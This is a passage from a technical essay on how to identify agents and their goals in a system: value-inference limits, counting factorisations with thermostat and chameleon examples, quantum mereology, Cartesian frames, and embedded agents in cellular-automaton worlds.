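Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about rewards or planners that we can't derive from observation. They point out that people constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. One common assumption, called noisy rationality, is that people choose better options more often than worse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it too strong because human errors are systematic. They hope that a few weaker assumptions will be enough to infer the rest from data, but finding those assumptions remains an open problem.

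We could also look inside the system. Their argument uses only the policy, so it can't distinguish the heater that looks up its setting from the one that calculates it. In the calculating heater, we can find the stored number 2 and change it to 3. The room then settles at 3, as we would expect if the heater consists of a planner and a separate goal. We would have no reason to expect this if the planner ignored its goal. Someone with a strong enough preference for short descriptions could still describe the altered heater as a different planner that ignores its goal, but they would need a new description for every number we store.

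This evidence doesn't settle whether a stored quantity is a reward or a penalty. The calculating heater might store each option's distance from 2 and pick the option with the smallest distance. We could call that distance a penalty or a reward, since the mechanism is the same either way. "Penalty" is the right word only by the convention that systems pursue rewards and avoid penalties. Inspection also doesn't help with the look-up heater, which has no separate goal to change.

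Behaviour in changed circumstances does not by itself rule out the degenerate pairs. If we extend the heater's policy to include its responses in a reversed room, where heating lowers the temperature, we can construct the same three degenerate pairs from the larger policy, and they are still about as short as the simplest pair. Such evidence becomes useful if we require a reward to refer only to temperatures and to stay the same in every room. A heater that learns to swap its settings brings both the normal and the reversed room to 2, so a reward for being near 2 explains its behaviour in both. The ordinary heater drives the reversed room away from 2 from most starting temperatures, so an explanation with the same reward must include a planner that acts as if heating still warmed the room. That explanation fits both a thermostat installed in the wrong building and a device that never had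 a goal.

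## When the given variables are the wrong ones

Every criterion so far started from a list of variables, but an agent that is easy to find in one set of variables can be undetectable in another. In the thermostat world, the list was T, H and C, and we only had to sort them into parts. If someone had numbered the 30 states and given us the rule as a table, we would have had to find the variables ourselves.

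*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) raises the same problem for Judea Pearl's methods, which infer from statistical data what influences what. Garrabrant points out that these methods rely heavily on the assumption that someone has already supplied the variables. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for example, may reason correctly about the wrong variables. Without experiments, we can't solve this by applying Pearl's standard methods to every variable that can be defined on the states, because many of these variables are functions of each other, which the methods can't handle.

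### Counting factorisations

Garrabrant treats a variable as a way of sorting the states into groups, one for each value. A factorisation is a set of these variables, called factors, each with at least two values, such that every combination of their values corresponds to exactly one state. The number of states is therefore the product of the numbers of values the factors have.

A set of four states has four factorisations. One is trivial, a single variable with four values. Any other must have two variables with two values each. We can split the states 0, 1, 2 and 3 into two pairs in three ways: 01|23, 02|13 and 03|12. Any two of these splits form a factorisation, which gives the other three.

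The only non-trivial way to factorise six states is into one variable with two values and one with three. We can arrange the states in a table with two rows and three columns in 6! = 720 ways. Reordering the rows or the columns doesn't change which states share a row or a column, so we divide by 2! × 3! = 12 to get 60 factorisations, or 61 with the trivial one. The same method gives 1 + 840 + 840 = 1,681 for eight states, where the terms count the factorisations with one, two and three variables. For 20 states, Garrabrant's table gives over three quadrillion. The thermostat world has about 1.9 × 10²⁹ factorisations, one of which is T, H and C.

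A set with a prime number of states has only the trivial factorisation. If we add a 31st state to the thermostat world to represent the building having burned down, T, H and C no longer form a factorisation, and no other set of variables can replace them.

A similar problem arises without a fire. After the first step, H always equals sign(2 − T), so only ten of the 30 states can still occur. T and C form a factorisation of these ten states, but no factorisation of them can include H. Each value of a variable in a factorisation must occur in the same number of states, and H's three values occur in four, two and four. A search limited to the states that can still occur would therefore never test {H} as a part. H would still be a variable in Garrabrant's theory, where a variable can be a function of several factors without being a factor itself.

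### A chameleon in three sets of variables

A chameleon sits on a background that is either light or dark and never changes. At each step, its skin takes on the colour of the background. Let A be the colour of the skin and E the colour of the background, with 0 for light and 1 for dark. Let Z be the mismatch, which is 0 if A and E are equal and 1 if they differ. Any two of these variables determine the third, so the three pairs are the three non-trivial factorisations of this four-state world.

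| Variables | Rule | Stochastic interaction (bits) | Variable that prevents a reliable match when frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and E | A′ = E, E′ = E | 1 | A |
| A and Z | A changes if Z = 1, Z′ = 0 | 1 | Z |
| E and Z | E′ = E, Z′ = 0 | 0 | Z |

The third column assumes that all four states are equally likely. Under that assumption, neither E nor Z alone gives any information about the skin, which was a single variable in the first row, although together they determine it. The world now looks like two things that don't interact, a background that stays the same and a mismatch that disappears. A search for the variables that interact least would choose these, just as it turned the walker on the 3×3 grid into two independent walkers.

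The last column applies the freezing test, with Z = 0 as the target. The test correctly identifies the skin in the variables A and E, but in the other two factorisations it identifies the mismatch as responsible for its own disappearance.

Interventions don't settle which factorisation to use, because setting one variable while holding the others fixed means something different in each. Changing E while holding A fixed puts the chameleon on a new background, whereas changing E while holding Z fixed recolours the background and the chameleon together, so the chameleon has nothing to respond to. The first intervention is easier to carry out physically, but nothing in the rule reflects that.

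A probability distribution over the states can help us choose the variables, since Garrabrant's factors must be statistically independent. Suppose the skin (A) and the background (E) start out independent, and are light with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. Then A and E are the only independent pair. If one of the two probabilities is 1/2, two pairs are independent, and if both are 1/2, all three pairs are. But this evidence is lost once the chameleon acts, because A then equals E, so E and Z are independent and A and E are not.

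### What physicists require of a subsystem

A version of this problem arises in quantum mechanics. The state of a quantum system is a vector in a Hilbert space, and an operator called the Hamiltonian determines how the state changes. Neither comes divided into parts. To describe two particles, physicists write the space as a product of two smaller spaces, the quantum counterpart of a factorisation. Kornyak (2021), in *Decomposition of a Quantum System Into Subsystems in Finite Quantum Mechanics*, notes that this is possible whenever the dimension of the space is a composite number. There are then infinitely many ways to do it. The study of how to choose among them is called quantum mereology, after the philosophical study of parts and wholes.

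Carroll and Singh (2020), in *Quantum Mereology*, look for a factorisation into a system and an environment in which the system behaves almost classically. They require

- robustness, meaning that certain states of the system stay nearly unentangled with the environment (entanglement is a quantum correlation that leaves neither part with a complete state of its own)
- predictability, meaning that a quantity such as position, if it starts with a nearly definite value, keeps one.

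Most Hamiltonians allow no such factorisation. A general interaction between two two-state systems has nine terms. Requiring an unentangled state to remain unentangled for a short time gives 45 equations, but there are only four adjustable numbers to satisfy them.

The algorithm scores each candidate factorisation in four steps:

1. Find the pair of quantities, one in each part, that comes closest to being undisturbed by the interaction.
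2. Start the system near each possible value of its quantity, with no entanglement.
3. Compute how fast entanglement grows and how fast the value spreads out.
4. Take the larger of these two rates and average it over the starting states.

The best factorisation has the lowest score. Weak interaction is neither sufficient nor necessary for a low score. If the interaction has the form λAB, where A belongs to the system and B to the environment, the entanglement after a short time t is about 2λ²t² Var(A) Var(B). A strong interaction therefore produces little entanglement if A starts with a nearly definite value. Carroll and Singh cite a theorem by Max Tegmark on which factorisation has the weakest interaction, and Tegmark argues that it isn't the classical one. The chameleon is a small example of the same thing.

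Carroll and Singh tested the algorithm on two identical oscillators coupled through their positions. They scrambled the factorisation in random steps, and the original had the lowest score. However, they excluded factorisations whose parts don't interact, because their analysis covers only strong interactions. This system has such a factorisation, since the sum and the difference of the two positions behave like separate oscillators. Entanglement between these would never grow, so robustness alone can't rule out this factorisation. The modeller also has to fix the sizes of the two parts in advance, and Carroll and Singh don't know whether the search is feasible in practice.

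In *Locality from the Spectrum*, Cotler, Penington and Ranard (2017) require locality instead. They call a factorisation local if the subsystems interact only in small groups, such as pairs. They start with only the system's energy levels, which determine the Hamiltonian except for the choice of basis. Ten two-state subsystems have 1,024 energy levels, but a Hamiltonian that couples them at most in pairs has only 436 adjustable numbers. Therefore, almost no list of energy levels belongs to a local Hamiltonian.

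When a local factorisation exists, it is usually the only one. Cotler and colleagues prove that if a single Hamiltonian of a given class has no second local factorisation, then almost none in that class has a continuous family of them, and they extend this argument to rule out isolated alternatives. They then searched numerically for such a Hamiltonian. In 1,000 trials with random chains of seven two-state systems, they found only the original factorisation or an equivalent one. This is good evidence for short chains, but they only conjecture the result for systems of any size.

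The Ising model, a row of spins that interact with their neighbours, is an exception. We can replace the spins with variables that record whether two neighbours agree, and the Hamiltonian keeps the same local form, apart from small corrections at the ends. These variables resemble the chameleon's mismatch Z. We need a run of these variables to recover one of the original spins.

Cotler and colleagues suggest preferring local variables because only these can describe observers who last. Their reasoning is that if the interactions weren't local, an observer confined to a few subsystems would soon spread over many. They add that locality may not be enough, because strong and chaotic interactions between neighbours could also spread the observer.

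### What carries over to classical worlds

Neither result applies directly to the thermostat world, because quantum evolution is reversible while the thermostat's rule isn't, and entanglement has no classical counterpart. Locality does have a classical counterpart. In a footnote, Cotler and colleagues mention four particles on a line that interact only on contact. We could also describe this system as two particles on a plane, but the interactions would then be non-local.

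The counting argument also applies here. Suppose a world has 1,024 states, and we want to describe it with ten bits so that the next value of each bit depends on at most two of them. At most 720¹⁰ rules on ten bits meet this condition, and there are 1,024! ways to assign the states to combinations of bits. So at most about 10²⁶⁶⁸ rules can be described this way, out of more than 10³⁰⁸² possible rules. Fewer than one rule in 10⁴⁰⁰ is local in at least one factorisation, so if we find a factorisation that works, it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

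Uniqueness is less secure. In a world with a thousand chameleons, each on its own background, we can describe each chameleon in any of the three ways and the rule remains local, so there are at least 3¹⁰⁰⁰ local factorisations. A similar quantum example wouldn't contradict the quantum result, which covers almost all Hamiltonians but not those made of separate, identical pieces. But worlds that contain agents may also be atypical, so the result may not apply to them.

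### Many frames for one world

If several factorisations are legitimate, we need a way to compare the agents they contain. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) offers one for decision theory. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function that gives the resulting world for each pair of options. We can write it as a matrix with the agent's options as rows and the environment's as columns. Each frame is one way of dividing the same set of worlds into an agent and an environment.

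In one frame for the chameleon, the agent chooses its skin colour and the environment chooses the background. In another, the agent chooses whether to match the background. Both frames contain the same four worlds, but only the first agent can guarantee dark skin, and only the second can guarantee a match. An agent that sees the background before it chooses has four options: always light, always dark, match and mismatch.

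A morphism from one frame to another consists of a function g from the first agent's options to the second agent's, and a function h from the second environment's options back to the first environment's. For every option a of the first agent and f of the second environment, the outcome of a with h(f) must equal the outcome of g(a) with f. For example, if a driver who can take the coast road or the highway discovers a third road, there is a morphism from her old frame to her new one. Similarly, both small chameleon frames have morphisms into the one with four options.

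This framework also removes the need to break the tie between {H} and {H, C}. Garrabrant and colleagues treat two rows as the same option if they lead to the same world in every column, and they treat columns the same way. They also allow coarser descriptions of the worlds. Suppose we record only the next temperature. Then the rows for {H, C} that differ only in the bystander bit are duplicates, and so are the columns for {H} that differ only in C. Once we delete the duplicates, both parts have the same matrix, with three rows and five columns, so they are the same agent at this level of description.

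But a Cartesian frame isn't a test for agency. Garrabrant and colleagues start with an agent that can choose freely among its options, and swapping the frame's rows and columns makes the environment the agent.

### Does dependence on a frame make agency arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues use the term "reference frame" for the four arbitrary choices on which, in their view, any verdict about agency depends. They argue for each in turn:

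- Boundary. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, we could draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or only around the last few layers, and the best policy may depend on which we choose.
- Source of action. A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over isn't the source of its own movement, while a bird that flaps its wings is. To make this distinction formal, Abel and colleagues turn to Kenton and colleagues' causal test, whose result depends on the variables in the graph.
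- Goal. Some goal fits every behaviour, so we need a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness for prediction, to pick out the meaningful ones.
- Adaptation. A policy that gives different outputs for different inputs seems adaptive. We can also regard it as a fixed function that never changes. Which description is right depends on what we count as a change in behaviour.

These arguments support the claim that how we classify a system depends on the frame better than they support the claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. The heater we discussed earlier had a fixed or adaptive rule, depending on whether we counted its memory bit as a variable or as part of the rule. But if two plausible frames give different answers about one system, it doesn't follow that all frames are equally good, or that they give different answers about every system.

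In physics, velocity also depends on a frame of reference, but once we choose a frame, velocity has a definite value. Exact formulas convert it from one frame to another, and all frames agree on whether two cars collide. Abel and colleagues don't yet have comparable formulas for agency, and they leave a precise definition of their frames to later work. Morphisms between Cartesian frames might provide part of the conversion for boundaries, but they don't cover goals or adaptation.

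Abel and colleagues also leave open how to choose a frame. One option they mention, following Dennett, is to prefer frames that help us predict or explain. By that standard, E and Z are excellent variables for the chameleon's world, because two separate rules predict everything in it. They become awkward only when someone repaints the background and leaves the chameleon alone, which changes both variables at once. A and E are better because people can change one without the other, which is a fact about the wider world in which the experiment takes place.

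### Worlds in which every variable has a place

People act at particular places, and the effects spread from there. Lewandowski and colleagues include this in their definition of a world. Each position holds a symbol that changes by the same local rule, as in the Game of Life, and all but finitely many positions are blank. To predict a cell in the Game of Life two steps ahead, we need to know its current state and those of the 24 cells around it. The world must also be able to run any computer program, which the Game of Life can.

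An embedded agent is then an automaton that runs inside this world. It has finite sets of positions for its inputs, its outputs and its internal state, with one function that updates the internal state and another that produces the outputs. If its internal state occupies 100 two-valued cells, it can distinguish at most 2¹⁰⁰ situations, so there are always behaviours it can't produce. This limit follows from the agent being part of the world, whereas in theories that keep the agent outside the world, it has to be added as a separate assumption.

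Locality settles some of the choices that Abel and colleagues call arbitrary, because the positions supply the variables. Lewandowski and colleagues also avoid choosing a programming language by using the world itself as the computer on which they measure program length. We still have to choose which positions make up the agent, and a glider soon leaves any fixed set of them.

Their measure of adaptive behaviour, called interactivity, might help us choose. It is the algorithmic complexity of the automaton's future inputs and outputs, minus their complexity given its past inputs and outputs. A motionless pattern scores low because its future is simple, and random noise scores low because its past doesn't help predict its future. But a long random recording that plays in a loop scores high without adapting to anything. Lewandowski and colleagues call the link between interactivity and adaptation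 speculative, and propose the measure as an objective for learning programs, not as a way to find agents. Nobody can compute interactivity exactly, so they approximate it by how much continued learning reduces a program's prediction errors.

The definition also takes the positions as given. If someone scrambled the states of such a world, we would have to recover the positions from the rule, and there could be several sets of positions that make the rule local. For example, we could treat each 2 × 2 block of cells in the Game of Life as one position with 16 symbols. Using blocks instead of cells hardly affects the search for agents. Each block depends only on nearby cells and each cell only on its block, so a glider occupies almost the same region in both descriptions.

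Other changes of variables do more damage. In a row of two-valued cells whose rule treats both values alike, we can replace the cells with variables that record whether neighbours agree. The new variables also follow a local rule. But to recover a single cell's value from them, we need the value of the cell at one end of the row and every new variable in between, so a part that was one cell wide now extends across much of the world.
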